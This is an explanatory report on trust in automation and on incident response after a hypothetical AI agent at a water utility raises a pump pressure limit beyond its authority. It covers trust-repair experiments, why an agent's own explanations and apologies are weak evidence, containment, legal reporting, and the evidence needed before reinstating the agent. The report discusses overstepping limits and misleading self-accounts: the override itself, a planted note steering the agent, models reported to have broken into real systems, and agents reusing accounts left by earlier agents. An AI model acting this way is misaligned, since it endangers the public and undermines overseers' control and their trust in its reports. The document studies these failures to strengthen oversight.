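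Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found signs of this trap. Their participants delivered medicines around a simulated hospital in 60 trials, either sending a robot on its own or steering it themselves. The researchers fitted a model with only two levels of trust, high and low, to the choices of 16 people. They estimated that someone with low trust who steered the robot had a 100% chance of still having low trust afterwards. Someone with high trust had an estimated 86% chance of moving to low trust after steering, although the robot had done nothing wrong in the meantime.

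But the participants who gave up on this robot were not making a mistake. It succeeded 75% of the time, and participants gained 50 points for a success, lost 100 for a failure and gained 30 for a delivery they steered by hand. Sending the robot on its own was therefore worth 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering it. It would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering by hand. Whether abandoning a system is an error depends on how well the organisation can manage without it, which cannot be judged from a fall in trust.

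Low use of a system is also weak evidence that its users are averse to it. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 people who protect the control systems of industrial plants. AI tools can detect attacks on these systems, but few plants use them. The barriers included limited data collection as well as low trust in vendors' technology. The practitioners also often had more trouble working out what an alarm meant than detecting that something was unusual, so a tool that only produces more alarms would be of limited use to them even if they trusted it completely. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which staff can see how a tool works.

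### When distrust spreads to other systems

The utility probably has other automation, such as a leak detector and a controller for the chlorine dose. Keller and Rice, in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), distinguish two ways people might trust several devices. People with component-specific trust judge each device on its own record, while people with system-wide trust treat all the devices as one system, so a fault in one lowers their trust in the rest.

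When one device fails, airline passengers seem to lose trust in others too. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes an experiment in which people without expertise in aviation rated their trust in several automated devices on an aircraft. When the oxygen masks failed, trust in the other devices was also lower, in most cases by nearly as much as trust in the masks. The participants had no information that anything was wrong with those other devices.

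Muir and Moray found a narrower effect in their simulated plant. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. The most likely reason for the difference is that their participants had operated the plant and could see which parts worked, while a passenger has to guess. If so, the people most likely to distrust the leak detector after the override are those furthest from the control room, such as board members and the public.

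Distrust that spreads from one system to another is sometimes justified. If the leak detector runs on the same AI model as the agent, or reads the same maintenance notes, whatever misled the agent could mislead the detector too. A mechanical relief valve uses neither, so distrusting it because of the override would be a mistake. Staff can tell these cases apart only if they know which systems share a model or inputs. Many will not know, because an AI model inside a vendor's product is not visible from outside.

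### Returning to reliance while the fault remains

Muir and Moray also found that the more participants trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Participants in Lee's fourth experiment likewise monitored untrusted automation more often. Monitoring trusted automation less is a sensible use of limited attention as long as trust is well calibrated. It becomes dangerous after an unexplained failure, because every uneventful day raises trust and so reduces monitoring. If the fault is still there, operators are then more likely to miss it the next time.

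An agent's recent record is most misleading when its fault is rare. Suppose the agent raises the pressure limit only when the tank is low, electricity is cheap and demand is high, which happens about once a month. Between those occasions it will make about 1,200 schedule changes, all of them good. Anyone who judges it by its recent record will conclude that the problem has gone away.

The hospital robot regained trust faster than that. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a single successful delivery moved a participant from low trust to high trust with a probability of 0.21, so the chance of returning to high trust within three straight successes was about even. Once back in high trust, participants sent the robot on every easy delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. This was a mistake, because its success rate was still 75% and the points still favoured steering it by hand, which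 is also why abandoning the robot had been reasonable.

People who tend to trust machines do not necessarily miss more faults. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. The utility would therefore gain little by choosing naturally suspicious people for the night shift. It would do better to set in advance how often someone checks the pressure limit, so that the checks do not depend on how much anyone trusts the agent.

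### From student volunteers to control-room staff

Most participants in these experiments were young and had little at stake. In both Michigan experiments, on picture recognition and on drones, their average age was below 25 and they could earn a performance bonus of up to five dollars. The automation failed in 10% to 30% of trials, and each experiment lasted about an hour or less. By contrast, a control-room supervisor works with the same system for years, sees few failures, and may have to answer for one at a public inquiry.

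Lee and See report a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They also describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot so much that they failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how readily trained staff would abandon a system, even a faulty one. Lee and See advise care in applying laboratory data to real operations, because trust at work also depends on procedures, colleagues and long experience. Conversely, Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn that much of the older research concerned highly trained users and may not apply to consumer products.

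Results can differ even between groups of students. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates. The original study had found that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the repeat, faith was not the best predictor of trust, and participants used the automation more than Muir and Moray's had. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. The failed replication concerns what trust is based on, so it does little to undermine the finding that trust falls after a fault, which several other experiments support. It is a good reason not to apply numbers from one group to another.

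Trust ratings are imprecise. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that people interpret the words in trust questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. They also argue that both a person's trust and the amount of trust a task requires change with the situation, even when nothing has failed. A supervisor might be content to leave the agent running on an ordinary day but want it off during a fire, when the town needs all the water pressure it can get, without having changed her opinion of it.

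There is much less evidence from real control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs an electricity transmission grid. It gives engineers evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation, which is meant to limit both overreliance and underreliance. Only experience with such a tool could show whether it does so after a serious error. The hospital robot experiment is also little help in predicting how people would react to an agent that oversteps its limits, because the robot failed at random and never chose a forbidden way to finish a delivery. Such an agent might damage trust more than these experiments suggest, since it gives people reason to doubt its methods as well as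 its skill.

Most of the experiments also follow one person and one machine, whereas staff at a utility talk to each other. Lee and See cite a 1995 study in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but the effect disappeared when they heard gossip that understated how often false alarms happened. Most of the utility's staff will never see the log entry for the raised limit, so their opinion of the agent will depend largely on what the supervisor tells them at the end of her shift and how her account changes as people repeat it.

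## Do explanations and apologies restore trust, and should they?

The supervisor's account of the override is the first of several the water utility's staff will hear. The agent's supplier will probably send an explanation and an apology, and the agent will produce both if asked. Psychologists have tested how such statements affect trust, first between people and later between people and robots. The effects on trust in robots are mostly small. Between people, the effects depend on what kind of failure the listener believes happened.

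### Apology and denial between people

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that her references had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In one version, she was said to have done this because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence (the skills the job requires). In the other, she was said to have done it deliberately, a failure of integrity (adherence to principles that the person relying on her finds acceptable). The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

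Apologies generally restored more trust than denials after accusations of incompetence, but less after accusations of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people weigh evidence. People accept that a skilled person can have a bad day, so they infer little about skill from one poor performance. But they assume that only a dishonest person would cheat even once, and that dishonest people behave honestly much of the time. An apology admits the act and promises improvement, and listeners believe that promise more readily about skill than about character.

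A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Neither apology nor denial restored trust completely. Applicants who denied the charge and were then found guilty were generally trusted less than guilty applicants who had apologised. When the charge was deliberate wrongdoing, however, those who had denied it scored hardly worse on most measures than those who had apologised. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and advise managers to reward honesty more.

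### Is an override a failure of competence or integrity?

One view is that software can fail only in competence, because it has no principles to betray. On this view, an agent that raises a pressure limit is defective in the same way as a valve that sticks, and engineers should look for the defect. This works well when the cause is a mislabelled field. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), on apologies by chatbots, raises the related objection that an apology requires beliefs and intentions, which a chatbot arguably lacks.

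The case for integrity rests on whether the agent keeps to the pressure limit, a principle that matters to the utility, and not on what, if anything, goes on in its mind. The evidence is also lopsided in the way Kim and colleagues describe. An agent that treated the limit as fixed would never choose to raise it, so one deliberate override is strong evidence that this agent doesn't treat it as fixed. A year of schedules within the limit is much weaker evidence that it does, because on most nights the limit didn't constrain the schedule. A supervisor can therefore reasonably give one such override more weight than thousands of good schedule changes.

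Esterwood and Robert (2022) suggested that a robot might also violate benevolence, the expectation that it will act for a person's good, by acting directly against that person's wishes. They noted that researchers had not explicitly examined such violations by robots.

If the agent got around the limit to finish its task, a failure of integrity is the better comparison. The comparison is still imperfect, because people treat bad character as nearly permanent, whereas engineers can replace a model or remove its permission to change the setting.

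Suppliers have an interest in how people describe an override. Kim and colleagues' applicant had filed the same incorrect return in both versions, and only the stated reason differed. A supplier that calls the override a bug is asking people to judge it more leniently, perhaps before anyone knows the cause. Fuoli et al. point out that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, while the experiments on trust between people favour denial after an accusation of deliberate abuse. A cynical supplier could conclude that it should deny that the agent ignored a limit, whether or not the agent did.

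### What robots' apologies and explanations achieve

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants that compared attempts to repair trust in a robot with making no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood said it is too small to be useful in practice (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

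Explanations and apologies are less likely to restore trust after repeated failures. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which a robot made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully repaired its perceived trustworthiness after the third mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

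The effect of an apology also depends on who hears it. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) put 400 people in a simulated warehouse where a robot fetched ten boxes. In four groups, the robot got three boxes wrong and either apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes. How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much of a mind each participant saw in the robot. The same apology could therefore reassure one operator and seem empty to another.

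The hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues compared four messages after a failed delivery. A short explanation was that the robot had mixed up the room numbers. A long one added what staff had done about the problem, for example that a smudge had confused its cameras and someone had cleaned the lens. The other two were an apology with a promise, and a denial that blamed something else, such as the room information. Their model gives the chance that each event left a participant with high trust:

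| Event | If trust was high before | If trust was low before |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

In an experiment with 16 participants, denial was best at preventing a loss of trust and long explanations were best at repairing it, but one successful delivery was about twice as likely to repair trust as a long explanation. With so few participants, the difference between 4% and 10% could easily be chance. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show how saying nothing would have affected trust.

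In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. On a 100-point scale, average trust was 76.5 after a successful delivery and 57.0 after a failed one. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. When the task was to count bricks, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8, regaining 38% of the loss. All the participants received the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it.

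The apology improved the robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. After the failed delivery and the apology, warmth ratings rose to the high 70s, but competence ratings reached only the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance, and 63% said so after two. For tasks such as counting, Naderi and colleagues recommend photographs, confidence scores and time-stamped logs over apologies.

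Researchers disagree about whether a robot should accept blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes results in which blaming external factors repaired trust best and citing a lack of integrity repaired it worst. But *Who's Sorry Now* cites evidence that accepting responsibility, for example by naming a faulty internal module, preserves trust better than shifting blame. Operators do not need to settle this dispute, because they need to know what actually caused the failure.

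### More trust in the same machine

The main objection to all these methods is that they change the operator's attitude without changing the system. If trust has fallen to the level the system deserves, raising it again is a mistake, however well the method works.

In the hospital experiment, the robots were no more reliable after an explanation than before it, so the assurance about the clean lens was unfounded. Participants still earned more points by steering by hand, which those with low trust did about half the time and those with high trust hardly ever did. Restoring someone's trust therefore lowered their score by about eight points per delivery.

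Dzindolet and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2003. Students used an automated aid to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when neither was warranted.

Defenders of trust repair can reply that trust often falls too far, and that an accurate explanation can help people decide when to trust a system. Someone who knows that a smudged lens causes failures can check the lens before sending the robot. If the utility learns which conditions lead its agent to raise the limit, the supervisor can watch the agent closely on those nights and rely on it more on others. Such an explanation should lower her trust in some conditions and raise it in others. If staff trust the agent more in all conditions after reading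 the supplier's letter, they probably found the letter reassuring but learned little from it.

This reply does not justify apologies, which contain nothing to help the supervisor decide when to rely on the agent. It also fails if the explanation is false. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites robot research in which showing people that a system had improved raised trust above its original level, while words alone never fully restored it after repeated failures. An operator should want trust to follow improvement in this way, provided that the improvement is real.

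Webb and Hunt propose a different goal, "trust satisficing", which means maintaining enough trust for the task instead of always restoring what was lost. This can involve building trust, reducing it when a robot is a poor match for the task, or taking back control so that the task requires less trust. For instance, if a person approved each of the agent's schedules, nobody would have to persuade the supervisor to trust the agent more.

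Their proposal is a framework for robots in dangerous settings such as search and rescue, and they have not shown that it works after an override. They envisage systems that estimate their human teammates' trust and adjust their own behaviour accordingly, and Mangalindan and colleagues plan to build a policy for managing trust in real time. Such systems call for caution, because one designed only to keep trust high, using the figures in the table, would deny every failure whenever trust was already high, even if the denial was false. Mangalindan and colleagues themselves advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

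### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An AI agent can usually explain its action fluently, but a language model writes that explanation as it writes any other text, from its instructions, the records it can see and the wording of the question. The explanation may be accurate, but the model does not produce it by inspecting the computation that led to the action. If the supervisor asks whether the agent misread a field, the question suggests an answer. If an attacker's note is still in the maintenance file, the agent may repeat the note's claim that engineering approved a higher limit. Such explanations have already misled a Replit user about his deleted data and Anthropic about why its models broke into real systems.

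An agent's apology also poorly predicts what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had gone. Each copy could apologise and choose a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust, before deciding whether to cooperate. Across 8,640 games, the models' words did not always match their actions. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept betraying the opponent even when the opponent cooperated.

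Ufeoshi and colleagues also let the models pay compensation, making apologies costly. After one side had betrayed the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral. So a costly apology was not a dependable signal either. The researchers do not treat the mismatch as proof of deception. They also cite research showing that language models often apologise superficially, or reverse what they have said, to satisfy a user. A game with invented penalties is also very different from pump scheduling.

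A promise from the agent gives even less reason to trust it than its explanation does. The agent may not remember the promise in its next task unless someone stores it where the agent will read it. Even then, the promise is just another instruction, and the agent has already overridden one.

The agent's account is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions a note about a higher limit, the supervisor can look for the note and check whether it was there before the change. The note would then be evidence, and it would be equally strong evidence if she had found it without asking the agent.

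### What the organisation or supplier should explain

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The utility can check an explanation and a repair if the supplier is specific enough, but it cannot check regret or a request for forgiveness, although they may be courteous.

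The explanation should start with what the agent did and when, which limit it crossed, and which records show this. It should then give the likely cause, the evidence for it, and the other causes investigators have not ruled out. The supervisor needs a cause specific enough to check, not "a configuration issue". For example, if the explanation says the agent wrote a pump speed into the field for the pressure limit, an engineer can look at the field and see whether the value makes sense as a speed.

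She also needs to know when it could happen again, which other products share the faulty part, and what the supplier has and hasn't changed. If the supplier has only added a sentence to the agent's instructions, it should admit that. The utility also has to explain its own part, including why the agent's account had permission to change the limit. Only testing can show whether the repair works.

Much of this will be unknown on the first day, and the supplier's lawyers may prefer to wait. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that declining to comment is a poor response to accusations of either incompetence or dishonesty, because it neither answers the charge nor promises any improvement. An early statement can separate what investigators have established from what they are still checking. The utility should date the statement, give every shift the same written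 version and correct it when the findings change. Otherwise, night staff may still be relying on an explanation that the engineers have abandoned.

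## What should an organisation do in the first hours and days?

When the water utility's shift supervisor finds the raised pressure limit, she doesn't know whether the cause is a mislabelled field, a planted note or the agent's own choice of how to do its task. Her first steps have to be right in all three cases. She also has to take them in the right order, because stopping the agent's program too early can leave the pumps in a worse state than before.

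### Make the process safe first

The agent's last command set a new limit in the pump controller. That limit will remain after the agent is switched off, and so will any schedule changes the agent has already queued. So the supervisor first checks the pressure, the tank level and the state of each pump, using gauges that don't depend on the agent, and photographs the settings before she changes any. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

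Restoring the old limit immediately could be a mistake. If the pressure is still above it, the protective controls may stop every pump at once. Water in a long main has momentum, and stopping it suddenly sends a pressure wave along the pipe, which engineers call water hammer. For a very quick stop, the change in pressure is

Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of the water, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the speed of the flow. With a density of 1,000 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1,000 m/s and a flow that drops by 1 m/s, the change is 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar. Many town mains normally run at less than that. The pressure beyond the pumps falls first, which can draw dirty groundwater in through leaks, and then rebounds, which can crack old pipe.

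The supervisor should therefore slow the pumps one at a time, clear the agent's queued commands and then restore the limit. If the pressure is climbing towards the point where pipes burst, stopping the pumps immediately may be less dangerous. Engineers should set the pressure for an immediate stop in advance.

She also needs to know how long the town can go without pumping. Suppose the hilltop tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, the fire service needs 500 in reserve, and the town uses 250 an hour. A full tank gives her (2,000 − 500) / 250 = 6 hours. The agent filled the tank overnight, so she has until noon. If it had left the tank a third full, she would have 40 minutes.

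The time available is different for other processes. A conveyor belt can usually stop where it is, but an electricity grid has to match supply to demand continuously, and some chemical reactors need cooling after they shut down.

### Full stop, advice only or a narrower range

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 2026 guidance recommends shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and failed or tampered-with monitors. An AI company that shuts down a system during tests mostly loses computing time. In a plant, the same policy is safe only if shutdown means switching to a fallback mode that keeps the pumps running.

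The utility has three main options:

| Option | What the agent can still do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | Fallback mode is ready and can outlast the investigation |
| Advice only | Propose schedules for a person to check and enter | Staff can run the pumps but need help with planning |
| Narrower range | Change pumps within limits that a separate device enforces | People and simpler controls cannot keep up with the process |

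While the cause is unknown, the utility should switch the AI system off completely if it can. Simple level switches could start a pump when the tank falls to 40% and stop it at 90%. The extra cost of electricity over a few days will be small compared with the cost of a burst main.

Limiting the AI system to advice takes more work than it might seem, because someone has to check each change it proposes. Forty schedule changes a day is one every 36 minutes, and checking them at five minutes each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A tired supervisor may start approving them without reading them. A planted note can also corrupt the system's advice as easily as its commands.

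Limiting the agent to a narrower range gives no protection if the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, or in a setting the agent's account can change, because the agent has just crossed a limit of that kind. A narrower range makes most sense for work that nobody can do by hand, such as balancing a power grid second by second, but even there a simpler, proven controller would be safer.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists other partial measures, including disabling individual tools and going back to an earlier model. Going back helps if an update introduced the fault, but the earlier model may have treated the limit in the same way. In the framework's example of divided responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and consults the lawyers, while an AI engineer does the work. All of them may be away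 from the waterworks at six in the morning, so the utility should give the shift supervisor written authority to stop the agent.

Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree before anything goes wrong. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing.

### Thresholds for going back to non-AI control

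Some decisions can't wait for a supervisor. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for an AI system's outputs. They give no values because these depend on the plant.

A performance threshold would have missed the override, so the utility also needs a threshold that is triggered when the agent exceeds its authority. If the agent's account tries, even unsuccessfully, to write to any setting outside its permitted list, the pumps should switch to control by the level switches. High pressure, a low tank or stale sensor readings could trigger the same change. Something other than the agent has to make these checks and act on them.

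Thresholds can also be too sensitive. If a check runs every minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 times, the plant will revert about 53 times a year. Each change disturbs the pumps, and staff will soon look for a way to disable the check. For noisy readings such as pressure, the utility could require three bad readings in a row. This would remove most false alarms if the errors are independent, but it would delay the response to a real fault by two minutes. A single attempt to write to a forbidden setting is enough reason to revert immediately.

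### Where a conventional cyber plan falls short

NIST (2025) finalised SP 800-61r3, its current guidance on responding to cyber incidents, in April 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that the guidance is for cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system may be the victim or target. In the override, however, the agent used its own valid account, so security staff looking for an intruder might find no malware or stolen password and conclude that nothing was wrong.

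NIST held a workshop on the problem in May 2026 and published the findings as Internal Report 8621. Participants said that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. They also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. NIST plans to extend SP 800-61 to AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadline.

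In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute judges an operator's readiness by how well it can observe an AI system and how precisely it can control that system. To avoid needlessly broad shutdowns, the institute recommends containing the smallest possible unit, such as one tool or data source, and keeping the rest running.

The US agencies, by contrast, recommend pausing similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved, according to the National Law Review. This advice is better suited to the first day, because nobody can identify the smallest faulty unit until they know the cause. If the utility stops too much, it pays more for electricity for a few days, but that is better than letting the fault continue. The Japanese approach becomes reasonable once investigators have traced the override to a specific source, such as one maintenance file.

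The institute also imagines an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause and choose what to contain, but it gives only hypothetical examples. An AI agent missed an incident in Anthropic's own records, so an operator has good reason to rely on fixed rules for the first few minutes and on people after that.

### Revoke access without destroying evidence

Stopping the agent's program achieves little if its passwords, keys and access tokens still work. The utility should disable the agent's account, end its open sessions and replace every key it could have read, including keys that belong to other systems. PocketOS lost its database through a key that belonged to another system. Before disabling the account, someone should check what else uses it. If the tank-level display logs in with the same account, the supervisor will no longer be able to see the tank level.

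The October guidance covers only credentials the organisation controls, as the Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar. The utility has to ask the supplier to revoke any that the supplier holds. He also recommends searching for anything the agent left behind, such as new app permissions or notes for other agents. This is a realistic concern, since agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

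Revoking access can conflict with preserving evidence, because restarting a computer or clearing a file may erase the best clues. If the agent is still acting, the utility should cut its access first. If it is idle and has no commands waiting, staff can spend a few minutes copying its working files and the maintenance notes. They should disable the agent's account instead of deleting it, to keep a record of its permissions.

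According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, its environment and its logs, including actions that the controls rejected. A series of rejected attempts before the limit changed would suggest that the agent was working around an obstacle, while a single write to a mislabelled field would look more like a mistake. A utility that rents its agent will not have the weights, so it should ask the supplier in writing to keep the exact version and not update it. Running the agent again later is no substitute for keeping this evidence, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions.

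These records may contain personal or security-sensitive information. The utility can restrict who reads them, but deleting them early to protect privacy could make it impossible to find the cause.

### Find out what else changed

The supervisor found one override, which may not have been the first. Engineers should take a saved copy of the settings from before the agent was deployed and compare it with the current value of every setting the agent's account could change. They can then search a year of the agent's log entries for writes outside the permitted list. An ordinary database query can search 14,600 entries in seconds, without another AI model.

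They also need to check the pipes. Pressure records should show which streets had excess pressure and for how long. A weakened joint may not leak until days later, so engineers should monitor the flow at night, when customers use little water and a new leak is easiest to see.

The utility should next check systems that share the agent's model, instructions, data or permissions. A leak detector that reads the same maintenance notes should stay out of service until someone has checked it. A chlorine controller with fixed rules can keep running, provided the agent's account could not change its settings. The US agencies recommend that people verify key facts and that any AI model used as a cross-check come from a different model family. The supplier should check whether its agents have done the same thing at other waterworks.

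### Tell those concerned

The utility needs to notify the next shift, the control engineers and the supplier within the first hour. It should notify hospitals and other customers who depend on steady pressure before changing how it runs the pumps. If the agent reached another organisation's systems, the US agencies recommend notifying that organisation even if it was not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people handling its response.

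AI developers have often been much slower. According to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim that hears after four months may have no logs left to examine.

Legal duties are narrower than this. The main ones divide between the utility and its supplier:

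| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply |
| EU NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Most medium-sized and large water suppliers | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Applies through national laws |
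| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators that CISA's rule covers | 72 hours | Depends on a final rule, for which CISA missed its October 2025 deadline |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

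The EU postponement took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, not Article 73 itself, but Article 73 has little practical effect without those rules. Once they apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will also have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. The provider may send the authorities an incomplete first report. Until it has informed them, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause.

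The override would probably not have triggered Article 73's reporting duty, even if that duty were already in force. No one was hurt, no water main burst and the water kept flowing. The duty also covers AI in water supply only if it is a safety component, and a scheduler that saves money on electricity may not count as one.

The American position is similar. An agent that uses its own valid account may not fit the legal definition of a cyber incident, and the October guidance is voluntary. Before it has an incident to report, a US utility should find out whether CISA's final rule is in force and covers utilities of its size. Its state drinking-water regulator may have separate rules on loss of pressure.

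Pending federal bills would change little for the utility. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Another, introduced by Senator Edward Markey in September, would create a five-member board with no regulatory powers to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. Reporting the override would therefore be largely voluntary. The agencies invite reports of control incidents and near-misses, which would help other operators using the same agent.

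### Fallback mode decays

All of this assumes that people can still run the pumps. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they may not be able to. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but they still have to step in when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who takes over from an agent in the middle of a fault doesn't have that time.

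In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

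Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Similarly, the utility's staff may remember how to start a pump but forget how many they need before the morning peak.

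CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in operational technology. Equipment also deteriorates, and procedures go out of date. A valve that nobody has turned for a year may stick, and a pumping timetable written before a new housing estate was built may leave the tank empty by morning.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The utility could schedule manual control on quiet shifts and run a longer drill every few months, at first with a full tank and extra staff. Later drills should include a morning peak and the normal night rota. If one person can't run the pumps, make the phone calls and protect the evidence at the same time, the utility has a staffing problem, and a written procedure won't solve it.

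The same drill should test whether the agent stops. Someone presses the stop while the agent is partway through a schedule, and an engineer times how long the pump controller keeps accepting the agent's commands. The engineer then checks that the agent's credentials can no longer change a harmless test setting and that no queued command takes effect later. The stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation or on an account the agent can change. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working even when the AI system is not working.

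## What evidence would justify trusting the system again?

The water utility's agent is out of service, level switches are running the pumps, and electricity costs a little more than before. Within days a manager will ask whether the agent can be put back in service. To answer, the utility needs evidence that the agent is trustworthy in the job it would resume. The staff's opinion isn't enough, because people may regain trust while the fault is still there.

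### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from most to least informative about a rare unauthorized action.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cause confirmed by experiment | Why the override happened and what else the fault could affect | Whether the repair works, and whether there are other faults |
| Tests on varied cases | What the repaired agent does when a limit is in its way | Conditions nobody thought to test |
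| Replay of the incident | Whether the new controls would have caught this override | Whether they would catch a different one |
| Failure-free operation | That frequent failures have stopped | Rare failures |
| Independent review | Whether the other evidence is complete and honest | Anything nobody collected |

The first evidence needed is a confirmed cause, because engineers need it to know what to repair and what to test. If they suspect the mislabelled field, they can recreate that night in a simulator and run the agent 20 times with the wrong label and 20 times with the right one. If the agent raises the limit 12 times with the wrong label and never with the right one, the label is very probably the cause. But 20 clean runs would not rule out further failures, because an agent that still raised the limit in 14% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing 20 without doing so.

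An untested explanation of a failure is much weaker evidence than a tested one. Anthropic's first account of why its models broke into real companies fitted the transcripts, but the company withdrew it six weeks later. In their October 2026 guidance, the US agencies ask operators to find the root cause as well as close the weakness an agent used, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

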